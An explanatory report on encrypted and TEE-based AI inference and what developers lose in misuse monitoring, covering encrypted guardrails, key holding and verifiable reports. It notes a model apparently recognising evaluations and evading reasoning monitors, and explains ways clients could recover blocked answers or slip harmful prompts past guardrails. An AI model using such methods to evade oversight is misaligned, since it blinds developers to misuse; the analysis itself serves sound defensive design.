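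Tests also rely on the model behaving the same way in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document describing the model's safety tests, that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. The finding does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra does this, but it makes good test results less reassuring and observation of real use more valuable. Relying on observation alone is also risky, because OpenAI reported in the same document that the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests.

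Testing reveals even less about users' intentions. Anthropic notes that an evaluation can show that a model has a biological capability, but not that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. Similarly, a test would have shown that Claude could convincingly play a dating companion, but not that a studio was passing thousands of such companions off as real people.

### What the server can still see

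Besides the time, size and network address of each encrypted request, the developer knows which account sent it and how the customer paid. OpenAI classifies account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customers' content, and an encrypted service could collect the same data.

The server can sometimes also work out the length of an answer. Belfort reports that a request to Bel-0 adds about 0.5 MB of network traffic, almost all of it the encrypted prompt, and that streaming a 100-token answer raises the total to about 1.4 MB. Each token therefore adds roughly 9 KB, so anyone who can measure the traffic can estimate how many tokens the client received.

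These data are most useful against large-scale abuse. Anthropic found that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 per account. One group of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through other people's homes. A developer could notice all this on an encrypted service, but it could not see the fixed instruction in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. That instruction showed what the operators wanted to copy.

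Small projects are harder to detect from traffic data. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Login records linked it to proxies also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned, and encryption would not have hidden that link. But one customer spent only about an hour drafting a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Traffic data alone would not have distinguished that hour from any other customer's work.

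Some researchers working on private AI acknowledge this problem. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) present a faster way to run language models on data split between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. They concede that more efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention", and suggest verifying who has access, limiting the rate of requests, and auditing outputs wherever the system deliberately reveals them.

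Access checks and rate limits would work just as well with FHE, but the developer could not audit outputs if only the client had the key. Stricter access checks would also take away some privacy, because a provider that required proof of identity to make up for unreadable requests would know more about who its customers are, even though it would know less about what they ask.

### The reply from the privacy side

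Defenders of privacy can answer that monitoring misses a great deal even when the developer has full access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have read those chats, but it had not switched on the filters meant to check them.

Working filters also let dangerous material through. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to study or redesign toxins, and its biology classifier did little to stop them. The classifier is designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and the same toxin research can lead to new medicines. A developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models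 for different steps.

Monitoring for misuse by a few users also puts everyone's privacy at risk. Stored conversations can leak, and a court can demand them. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a court in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never kept their data. DeepLearning.AI also objects that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit of its new system. Customers therefore cannot tell what might lead someone to read their conversations.

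The people exposed may not be the developer's customers. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and some of their requests contained sensitive information that Anthropic's investigators could see. But the case also supports monitoring, because Anthropic discovered the forwarding by investigating.

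The strongest reply is that encrypting an open-weight model removes very little oversight, because the model is already public. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and run it on their own computer, where no developer monitors it. A criminal gains nothing from using the same model through Bel-0, which is slower and far more expensive, and whose server records an account or at least a network address.

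The comparison is less convincing for models that people cannot download. The chikungunya platform's operator could redirect blocked requests to more permissive models, which suggests that one company's safeguards partly move misuse elsewhere. But switching models can also leave the user with a less capable one. When a researcher planned experiments to adapt a dangerous bird-flu virus to mammals, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models. The researcher had to continue the work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis.

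The harm from losing oversight to encryption therefore depends on how far a model is ahead of the ones people can run privately. Anthropic's policy reflects this to some extent, because it still offers zero retention for models below its Covered Model thresholds, although its real-time classifiers still read that traffic. FHE can currently run only models far below those thresholds. The conflict will become serious if encryption gets fast enough for models like Fable 5.2, which many privacy-conscious customers want to use and developers are least willing to run unobserved.

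## Can safety checks run on encrypted data?

A server can run a safety check on ciphertexts just as it runs a model on them. In September 2026, Min and colleagues demonstrated this with HE-Guardrail, a system that blocks harmful requests to an encrypted language model. The server runs a guardrail, a separate check that classifies a request or response as safe or harmful. If the result is harmful, the client receives a refusal. Only the client has the secret key, so the server never reads the request, the answer or the guardrail's decision.

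### How an encrypted decision blocks an answer

The guardrail's decision is an encrypted number g, which is 1 for a safe request and 0 for a harmful one. The server always computes the model's answer, Y, and also prepares a standard refusal, R. It then returns

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise.

The client gets only the answer when g is 1 and only the refusal when g is 0. The server does the same multiplications in both cases, so it cannot tell which text it has sent. It also pads a short refusal with end markers so that the refusal takes up as many ciphertexts as a full answer.

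To compute g, the server must check whether the guardrail's score for a request is above a threshold. CKKS cannot compare two numbers, so the server subtracts the threshold from the score and applies polynomials that push positive numbers towards 1 and negative numbers towards −1. A simple one is (3x − x³)/2. If a score is 0.2 above the threshold, applying this polynomial six times gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995. Adding 1 and then dividing by 2 gives g = 0.998. A score 0.2 below the threshold gives g = 0.002. But a score 0.01 above the threshold reaches only 0.11 after six rounds, which makes g about 0.56. Min and colleagues apply three stronger polynomials in sequence, of degrees 15, 27 and 29, which leave far fewer scores undecided.

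Even with these polynomials, g is not exactly 0 or 1, so a blocked answer can leave a trace. Min and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The model has chosen the first token, so Y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal calls for the fourth, so R = (0, 0, 0, 1). If g = 0.01, the client decrypts

0.01 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.99 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99).

The fourth number is the largest, so ordinary software would display the refusal. But a client who looked at the raw numbers would see the 0.01 and know that the model had chosen the first token. The client could repeat this for every token and read the whole blocked answer.

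The server prevents this by adding random noise multiplied by 1 − g. With noise of (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client gets about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The fourth number is still the largest, but the client can no longer tell which of the others contains the trace. For an accepted request, 1 − g is close to zero, so the noise almost disappears and does not damage the answer.

This protection can fail if a score falls so close to the threshold that g is 0.4, because the blocked token then gets a value of 0.4, which stands out clearly from noise of this size. A client could also expose the trace by sending the same blocked request many times and averaging the replies, because only the noise changes between them. More accurate polynomials and limits on repeated requests would help. Min and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how often a client could recover a blocked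 answer.

### How well the encrypted guardrails work

Min and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three existing guardrails, one at a time. Llama Guard is a separate eight-billion-parameter language model that labels the request as safe or unsafe. JBShield compares the protected model's internal values with patterns typical of harmful requests and jailbreaks. GradSafe calculates how the protected model's weights would have to change for it to comply with the request, and compares that change with those for known unsafe requests.

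They tested these guardrails on 2,215 attacks from six published collections. Five contain single prompts, and the sixth contains 600 conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several turns. A separate classifier judged whether the model's answers were harmful. They also used 1,805 benign prompts, including 1,000 from a collection meant to reveal guardrails that refuse too much.

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, so encryption had almost no effect on their accuracy. The encrypted versions' weaknesses come from the original guardrails.

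| Guardrail | Attacks blocked | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Benign prompts blocked | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.0% | None | None |
| Llama Guard | 61.3% | 7.1% | 33 of 1,805 | About 140 GiB when run separately |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 11.0% | 1 of 1,805 | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 37.7% | 10.8% | 3 of 1,805 | About 110 GiB |

The attack percentages are averages that weight each collection equally. Llama Guard blocked 61.3% of attacks but reduced harmful answers by only about a third, from 11.0% to 7.1%. Most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway because of the model's own safety training. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of attacks but prevented no harmful answers. The share of attacks a guardrail blocks can therefore greatly overstate the protection it adds.

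Llama Guard did best on one collection of single prompts, where harmful answers fell from 13.0% to 2.0%. On the multi-turn conversations they fell only from 16.3% to 16.2%, and each of the three guardrails let at least 98.5% of these conversations through. Across all attacks combined, Llama Guard cut harmful answers by roughly a quarter, from about 297 to 227. Min and colleagues point out that staff at an ordinary service can at least read a conversation that the guardrail has missed, which encryption prevents.

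The guardrails did not delay the final answer. They ran on a second Nvidia H200 GPU and always finished before the first GPU had generated the answer, which was up to 200 tokens long. The server can also run Llama Guard without extra memory for ciphertexts by packing its data into the same ciphertexts as the main model's. But each request then takes up twice as much space, so a batch holds eight requests instead of 16. Either way, the provider pays for more computing per request.

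Min and colleagues excluded guardrails that check the finished answer, to avoid delays. Those guardrails could catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, and the delay might be acceptable. At Bel-0's speed, a model of similar size might take about five seconds to check a 100-token answer that took a minute to write. But users would have to wait for the whole answer instead of watching it appear.

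### Blocking a request without knowing about it

The server never learns g, so it can block a harmful answer without knowing that anyone asked for one. HE-Guardrail can do only the first of the developer's five monitoring tasks, which is blocking in real time. The developer cannot warn a user, suspend an account or tell another company about an attack, so an attacker can keep trying until something works. The developer also cannot find out which attacks got through or which harmless requests the guardrail refused, so it has no examples from real use to help it improve the check.

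The server could make repeated attempts harder without decrypting anything. After each request, it could add 1 − g to an encrypted counter, and use a second encrypted comparison to refuse all further requests once the counter passed ten. This would limit an attacker as much as closing the account after ten blocked attempts. But the server's operator would not know that anyone had in effect been suspended, and would learn of a wrongful suspension only if the customer complained. The counter would also work only while the client kept the same key, so the server would have to limit how often clients could change keys.

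### What one revealed bit would add

If the keyholder decrypted each decision and gave the developer one bit, 1 for a flagged request and 0 for any other, the developer could count the flags and act on accounts with many of them.

A single flag would be weak evidence that a request is harmful. If a service received a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and Llama Guard performed as it did in the tests, it would flag about 61 of the harmful requests (61.3%) and about 18,300 of the others (1.83%). Only about one flag in 300 would be correct.

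These two rates come from different test sets, and neither represents real traffic. The 61.3% is an average over collections of known attacks, and real attackers may choose methods that work better. The 1.83% may be too high, because more than half of the benign prompts came from the collection that tests for excessive refusals. On the other 805 prompts, the rate was 1.37%, which would still mean about 13,700 false alarms. A lower rate of false alarms would help a lot, but JBShield, which had the lowest, flagged none of the attacks that produced harmful answers.

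Flags are more informative when the developer can count them by account. At the same rates, someone who sent 300 attack prompts would get about 184 flags, and an ordinary customer who sent 300 requests would get five or six. The developer could reasonably suspend the first account without reading anything. This comparison assumes false alarms are spread evenly across customers, but they may be concentrated among those, such as toxicologists, whose normal work resembles misuse.

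The flags would hardly help against multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard blocked 1.5% of those conversations and 1.83% of benign prompts, so a flag would not be evidence of such an attack.

On an ordinary service, an investigation starts with a flag, as in the chikungunya case. A developer with only the bit could not read the flagged content to separate the 61 correct flags from the 18,300 false ones. It could run a second, more careful check under encryption and ask for another bit, but each additional bit tells it more about the user.

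Even a one-bit flag can reveal a lot if the server chooses what to check for. A dishonest server could replace the safety classifier with a check for the name of a particular drug or politician, and the keyholder would decrypt the result without noticing. The keyholder therefore needs some assurance that flags come from the agreed check before sharing them. The keyholder should also round each flag to 0 or 1 before sharing it, because an unrounded CKKS result can expose the secret key.

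### Proofs of correct computation

Verifiable computation lets one party prove to another that it ran a particular program correctly, without the other having to repeat the work. A simple method for matrix multiplication shows why this is possible. Suppose a server claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4) times B = (5 6; 7 8) is C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and multiplies B by them to get 16 and 22. Multiplying A by 16 and 22 gives 60 and 136. Multiplying C by the original 2 and 1 should give the same pair, and it does. If the server had written 23 in place of 22, the checker would have got 61 and noticed the error. Some errors escape a particular choice of numbers, but a few random trials make that very unlikely.

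Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. A practical proof for an encrypted model would also have to cover bootstrapping and polynomial approximations. It would have to be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, because otherwise the checker would need to see the developer's weights. Creating such proofs usually takes many times more computing than running the original program, and an encrypted language model already takes a lot of computing to run.

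HE-Guardrail assumes that the server follows the protocol. If the server supplied a proof, the keyholder could instead verify that a flag came from the agreed guardrail and an answer from the agreed model.

Min and colleagues assume that the client encrypts its prompt correctly. The model and Llama Guard each need their own encrypted version of the prompt, with different instructions around it. If the client prepared both, it could send a harmful request to the model and a harmless one to Llama Guard. The developer could prevent this by requiring the client to supply a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same request, or by having the server make both versions from one encrypted prompt.

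The client could run the safety classifier on its own device, where the prompt is readable. It would then send the encrypted prompt with a proof that the classifier had approved it, and the server would reject any request without a proof. The developer would know that every accepted request had passed the classifier, and nobody would have to decrypt a flag. But an attacker could privately rewrite a prompt until the classifier approved it, and the developer would never see the failed attempts. The client's device would also need a copy of the classifier, which would make the classifier easier to study.

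Proving that a server ran a guardrail does not make the guardrail more accurate. Llama Guard misses nearly all multi-turn attacks, and it would still miss them if the server proved that it had run the check.

### Running the checks in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that runs declared code on data the machine's owner cannot read. Unlike homomorphic encryption, a TEE processes the data in readable form, so the model and its classifiers can run there almost as they would on an ordinary server.

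Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run an AI model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code inside it and signs a document, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and a public key. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects. If they match, the device uses the public key to encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back. The same design can also protect the developer's weights from the company that owns the machines.

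A matching fingerprint is useful only if someone has checked what the code does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available to everyone who relies on it, including users. People also need to know that the running program was built from that source. The most reliable way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical program.

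In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. This is still true of the largest models.

Meta already offers a chatbot that runs in TEEs, Incognito Chat, which it announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app and planned to introduce over the following months. Christakis and Swire (2026) explain in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta runs safety classifiers, including a version of Llama Guard, next to its Muse Spark model. The classifiers can trigger a refusal, and the system can temporarily block a user who repeatedly tries to get around them. All of this happens inside the TEE, and the refused prompt, the classifier's decision and the refusal never reach Meta's other systems. Meta is therefore in much the same position as the operator of a server running HE-Guardrail.

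Meta knows even less about its users than a typical encrypted service would, because an independent company relays each request. The relay knows the user's identity but cannot read the content, while Meta receives the encrypted content without the identity. Meta therefore lacks much of the account data that a developer could otherwise use to detect large-scale abuse. Conversations also disappear when the user leaves the chat, so the classifiers cannot compare sessions.

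These are Meta's design choices, not hardware limits. Code in a TEE can send out any information that its designers declare, without anyone handing over a key. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, describes a demonstration in which a model's owner lends it to someone else inside a TEE. The borrower cannot take the weights, and the owner receives trustworthy figures on the borrower's usage and can switch the model off. A chatbot's TEE could likewise report the number of flags for each account, or the category and severity of an alert. Attestation would let users check that it reported nothing more.

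A TEE could even encrypt flagged conversations for a reviewer to investigate. Users would have to accept that some of their conversations might leave the TEE, and at Llama Guard's false-alarm rate, most of those would be harmless.

Developers may prefer not to receive such reports. Christakis and Swire observe that many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, so a company that cannot read conversations reduces its legal risk, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have relied on recovered chat logs in cases against OpenAI and would have far less evidence without those logs.

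### Confer and its planned use in Meta AI

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, runs a chatbot called Confer that also uses TEEs. According to heise's *Confer*, the user's keys stay on their device and the source code is public. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* adds that people with technical knowledge can check whether the server is running the published code.

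In a post quoted in Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Marlinspike later announced that he would integrate Confer's technology so that it "underpins Meta AI", and that Confer would remain independent. It is unclear whether the integration has happened. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says Incognito Chat is built on Private Processing, a system developed for WhatsApp, and does not mention Confer. Meta had been using Private Processing for other WhatsApp features since 2025, so the launch of Incognito Chat is not evidence that Meta AI runs on Confer's technology.

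Marlinspike also rejects the way large developers look for misuse. In October 2026, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that they were building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger than any before it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*. He would prefer that developers monitor the models, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general ones.

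This would suit a TEE well, because the narrow models could read everything inside it and report only on the general model's behaviour. The narrow models would detect a general model that deceives its users or keeps acting after they tell it to stop. They would be less useful when the general model behaves normally and the user is the problem, as with the dating-app studio.

### What each approach asks people to trust

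FHE users rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, while TEE users rely on a chip and the people who look after it. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Users no longer have to trust the cloud provider's promise not to look at their data, but they have to trust the chip's maker to have designed it without serious flaws.

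The code around the chip can fail too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of Meta's system, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the TEE loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the TEE's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used the file to add code that copied every message, and users' devices would still have accepted the attestation. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into one TEE reuse its attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

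Meta fixed the serious problems before launch and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI, but only if developers get hundreds of details right. Systems that nobody has examined as closely may still have serious flaws.

Physical access is harder to defend against. Trail of Bits notes that the AMD technology Meta uses does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and Christakis and Swire cite researchers who broke TEEs by intercepting data on its way to a computer's memory. A developer that owns the data centre has the best access to the machines, and it is also the party users want to keep out. dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations" against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and would rather run AI on users' own devices. With FHE, someone who opened the server would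 still find only ciphertexts.

| Approach | What users have to trust | What the developer has to trust | What the developer learns about content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted guardrail | The lattice problem, their own device's software, and the server to run the agreed model | The guardrail, and clients to encrypt requests correctly | Nothing |
| Encrypted guardrail with revealed flags | All of the above, whoever decrypts the flags, and the server to run the agreed check | The guardrail, clients, and whoever decrypts the flags | One bit per request |
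| Encrypted guardrail with proofs | The lattice problem, their own device's software and the proof system | The guardrail and the proof system | Nothing, unless someone also reveals flags |
| Classifier in a TEE | Their own device's software, the chip's maker, the data centre's physical security, and whoever checks the code | The classifier and the TEE | Whatever the declared code reports |

A developer that wants to know about misuse of its strongest models can learn more from a TEE than from FHE. A TEE can already run those models at practical speeds, compare requests within a conversation and report selected facts, but a hidden flaw could expose users' readable text. FHE with an encrypted guardrail makes more sense for a customer whose main fear is the owner of the machines, such as a company sending trade secrets to a competitor's cloud. It protects the customer better against the provider,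 but the provider will never find out what its guardrail missed.

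## Can the keyholder be trusted to do the monitoring?

Whoever holds the secret key can see what an encrypted guardrail missed. A developer that cannot read its model's exchanges therefore has to rely on the keyholder to notice and report failures and misuse.

To monitor the model well, the keyholder has to see enough outputs to spot a pattern. It needs the skill to recognise a failure, which might take a doctor in one case and a security engineer in another. It needs a motive to report what it finds, even when the report is embarrassing or expensive. It must be able to stop the model, or quickly reach someone who can. It also has to keep the key safe from thieves and from anyone who might force it to decrypt something improperly.

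### Five possible keyholders

A user who holds their own key can read all of their own exchanges and has good reason to complain if the model harms them. A stolen key exposes only one person's exchanges. But people often ask a model about things they don't understand, so they may not notice a wrong answer, and they can't see anyone else's exchanges. The arrangement doesn't work at all for detecting misuse, because the only person who could report it is the one misusing the model. For example, the dating-app studio and the operator of the chikungunya platform would both have held the keys to their own exchanges.

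A hospital or bank employs people who can judge the model's answers, and it often learns later whether the answers were right. A developer usually lacks this information even when it can read everything. It may see that a model rated a patient as low-risk, but not that the patient had a heart attack a month later. An organisation can also supervise its staff. *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI*, a 2025 paper by Bitar and two IBM colleagues, describes a gateway, a company server that holds the keys for all employees, encrypts their requests and decrypts the answers. Such a gateway could run ordinary guardrails on the readable text. But the organisation has mixed motives for reporting problems, because a report may protect its patients or customers but also invite lawsuits. Some organisations, like the dating-app studio, are themselves the source of the harm.

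The developer knows the model best, can compare all its clients and can withdraw the model at once. But if it holds the key, clients have no privacy from it, and the encryption protects them only from the owner of any rented machines. Being able to read the outputs also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Anthropic, for example, could read the contractor chats on which its filters were off for eleven months.

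An independent body, such as an auditor, has less to gain from hiding a failure. If it worked with several developers, it could track attackers who move between platforms, which no single developer can do. It would need experts in many fields, funding that did not depend on pleasing developers, and a contract or law that let it suspend a model. It would also hold keys to many clients' data, which would make it a valuable target.

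A government has the most power, since it can order a model off the market and punish a company that refuses. Its courts can review how officials use the key. But many users want encryption to keep governments out, and a government that held the key could use it for surveillance.

| Keyholder | Sees the outputs | Recognises failures | Has a motive to report | Can stop the model | Resists theft and coercion |
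|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | Their own | Sometimes | Strong if harmed, none if misusing the model | Only for themselves | Weak, but a theft exposes one person |
| Hospital or bank | Those of its staff | Often, because it learns the outcomes | Mixed | Only on its own premises | Varies; a theft exposes one organisation |
| Developer | Those of all clients | Good on the model, poor on outcomes | Mixed | Yes | Often good security, but a large target and open to court orders |
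| Independent body | Those that clients or the law provide | Depends on its experts | Fairly strong if its funding is secure | Only with a contract or legal power | A large target unless it splits the key |
| Government | Those that the law provides | Depends on the agency | Strong for public safety, weak for its own abuses | Yes | A large target, and may itself do the coercing |

The deploying organisation is the best keyholder for monitoring specialised work because it knows the outcomes, but it is a poor choice for catching deliberate misuse. Every alternative keyholder reduces the privacy that encryption provides.

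### A heart-disease model that begins to miss cases

Encrypted diagnosis can already be fast enough for hospitals. In Bitar's tests on a 48-core server, a small neural network for detecting heart disease took 0.17 seconds to make a prediction on encrypted data.

Suppose ten hospitals use such a model, each with its own key. The model normally misses 10% of patients who have the disease. The hospitals then switch to a new blood test that gives lower readings in women under 50. Some of these readings fall outside the range where the model's polynomials are accurate, so the model begins to miss 25% of cases among these women.

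Each hospital sees the predictions and, eventually, the diagnoses. Over three months it treats 20 women under 50 who turn out to have heart disease. The model would normally miss two of them but now misses about five. Even at the normal error rate, a hospital would see five or more misses in 20 cases about 4% of the time. If it checked 25 groups of patients, it would get about one such false alarm every three months, so its staff could reasonably put five misses down to chance. At the new error rate, a hospital has a 41% chance of seeing fewer than five misses, so many hospitals would get even less warning.

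Together, the ten hospitals have about 50 misses in 200 cases, when about 20 would be expected. At the normal error rate, the chance of 50 or more is less than one in 100 million. But no hospital has the others' figures. The developer, which is connected to all ten, sees only ciphertexts, and their number, size and timing have not changed. Testing the unencrypted model on old data would not reveal the problem either, because the old data came from the old blood test and the unencrypted model doesn't use the polynomials.

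Without encryption, the developer could have seen the model's risk scores for younger women fall in all ten hospitals at once. That would have been a strong hint of a problem, but the developer would still have needed the hospitals' diagnoses to find out how many cases the model was missing.

A short monthly report from each hospital would give the developer most of the monitoring information it lacks, without any patient's record leaving the hospital. For each group of patients, the report would give the number the model assessed, the number who had the disease, the number of cases it missed, and the number of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. It would also include the model's version and the blood test used, so that the developer could compare hospitals before and after the switch.

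Small counts can still identify people, for example if a rural hospital treated only one woman in the group. The hospitals could therefore encrypt their counts under a shared public key. The developer would add the ciphertexts, the easiest operation in FHE, and the keyholders would decrypt only the totals, 200 and 50. To reproduce the fault, the developer would then need a few example records, either artificial or shared with patients' consent.

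The counts of missed cases will probably be late and too low, because a woman whose disease the model missed may only be diagnosed months later at a different hospital. The reports also depend on hospitals doing the follow-up work. A developer could require reports by contract, but could not easily tell a hospital with few failures from one that did not look for them.

### Splitting the key among several holders

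The hospitals need a shared key that no single party can use to decrypt one hospital's counts. Threshold decryption provides this. It usually relies on a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, which encodes a secret in a curve.

Suppose five holders are to share the toy key, 5, so that any three can use it. Someone draws a random curve with height 5 at x = 0, such as

5 + 2x + x².

The five shares are the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 8, 13, 20, 29 and 40. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its height at x = 0. The first three holders calculate 3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5. The second, third and fourth calculate 6 × 13 − 8 × 20 + 3 × 29, which is also 5.

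Two holders cannot do this. The first two know the curve passes through 8 and 13, but so does 7 − x + 2x², which would make the secret 7. Every other possible secret also has a curve that fits. Real systems do this arithmetic in a finite number system, where two shares give no information about the secret.

The holders can decrypt without reassembling the key. To decrypt the toy ciphertext (579, 396), the first three holders each multiply 579 by their share, which gives 632, 527 and 580 modulo 1000. The same formula gives 3 × 632 − 3 × 527 + 580 = 895, which is 5 × 579 modulo 1000. Subtracting 895 from 396 gives 501 modulo 1000, so the answer is 5. In practice, each holder also adds noise to hide its share.

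In this example, whoever drew the curve knew the key. Real holders can generate the key jointly so that no one person knows it, as Bitar notes. They have to exchange messages for every decryption, so threshold decryption is better suited to monthly totals or rare investigations than to every word of a chatbot's answer.

A three-of-five scheme is much harder to corrupt than a single keyholder, provided the holders fail independently. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least three are corrupt is

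10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. That is roughly one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single holder. Three holders could also block an investigation by refusing to decrypt, and the chance of that is the same if each has a 5% chance of refusing.

However, the holders are probably not independent. They may run the same software on the same company's cloud, live under the same government, or depend on money from the same developer. Suppose each holder's total risk of corruption is still 5%, but this includes a 1% chance of an event that corrupts all five at once, such as a flaw in their shared software. The chance that at least three are corrupt then rises to about 1.1%, nine times the figure for independent holders. Choosing holders in different countries who use different software would reduce this risk but would make decryption slower to organise.

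The risk also grows over time. If the 5% risk applies to each year and a thief keeps every stolen share, the chance of losing at least three shares within ten years is about 32%, even with independent holders. The holders can prevent this build-up by regularly adding a new random curve with height zero at x = 0. This changes everyone's share without changing the key, so old stolen shares can't be combined with new ones.

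Splitting the key doesn't protect against holders who are honest but mistaken. In a cryptographic box, where the holders act as gatekeepers for a powerful AI, one persuasive answer might convince all five holders.

### Requests that a decryption service cannot check

Holders can also approve a decryption without knowing what they are decrypting. Bitar describes this problem for a company that encrypts its model and leases it to a client, who runs it on their own machine. The client must not get the key that decrypts the answers, because it would also decrypt the model. A separate decryption service, perhaps in a TEE, can hold the key and decrypt answers on request.

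The client can cheat by submitting part of the encrypted model in place of an answer, and the service cannot tell the two apart. Bitar concludes that it is still difficult to check that the service receives only legitimate requests.

A list of forbidden ciphertexts would not protect the weights. Suppose the toy ciphertext (123, 818) encrypts a secret weight of 2, and the service refuses to decrypt it. The client adds 400 to the second number and submits (123, 218), which is not on the list. The service subtracts 615, gets 603 modulo 1000 and returns 6. The client then subtracts 4 to recover the weight.

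The service could look at each decrypted result and reject suspicious ones, but a result of 6 would not look suspicious. To protect the client's privacy, Bitar also recommends hiding the results from the service with a mask, as in blind decryption, but then the service cannot inspect them.

Monitoring gives a dishonest server the same opening. If an independent body decrypts safety flags for a developer, the developer could submit an encrypted piece of a client's prompt and claim it was a flag. A threshold scheme would not prevent this, because five honest keyholders could not recognise the trick any better than one could.

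The body can limit how much each request reveals by rounding every result to a single bit and allowing one decryption per request. A 100-token answer can contain about 1,700 bits, so a server might need about 1,700 decryptions to read it, compared with one if the body decrypted whole texts. Showing that each bit came from the agreed check would still require a proof of correct computation.

### Reports that a developer can verify

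Encrypted messaging services cannot read the messages they carry, so they rely on recipients to report abuse. But a recipient could invent a message to get someone banned, so Facebook introduced message franking to tell real reports from invented ones.

The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a fingerprint of the message. It puts the key inside the encrypted message and sends the fingerprint alongside. Facebook signs the fingerprint but learns nothing about the message unless the recipient reports it. If they do, their app sends Facebook the text, the random key and the signature, and Facebook recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the one it signed.

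The details of message franking are easy to get wrong. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) broke the version that Facebook used for images and other attachments. The attack let a malicious user send an abusive image that the recipient could see but not successfully report.

An encrypted AI service could work similarly. The server would keep a fingerprint of each ciphertext it returned. To report an answer, a keyholder would reveal the text and provide a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext decrypts to that text. The keyholder would share this proof instead of the raw decrypted numbers because those numbers could expose the key.

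The developer can check many failures more simply by running the unencrypted model on the readable prompt, which the keyholder sends. Encryption hardly changes a model's answers, so most genuine failures should reappear if the model chooses its tokens without randomness. The main exceptions are faults that encryption causes, like the one in the heart-disease model.

Franking works for messages because the recipient is often the victim. When someone misuses an AI model, the recipient of the output is the wrongdoer and has no reason to report it. The people who paid to chat with the dating-app studio's personas were victims, but they had no key to the studio's exchanges with Claude and did not know that an AI was writing to them. Verifiable reports are therefore useful mainly for failures that harm the keyholder.

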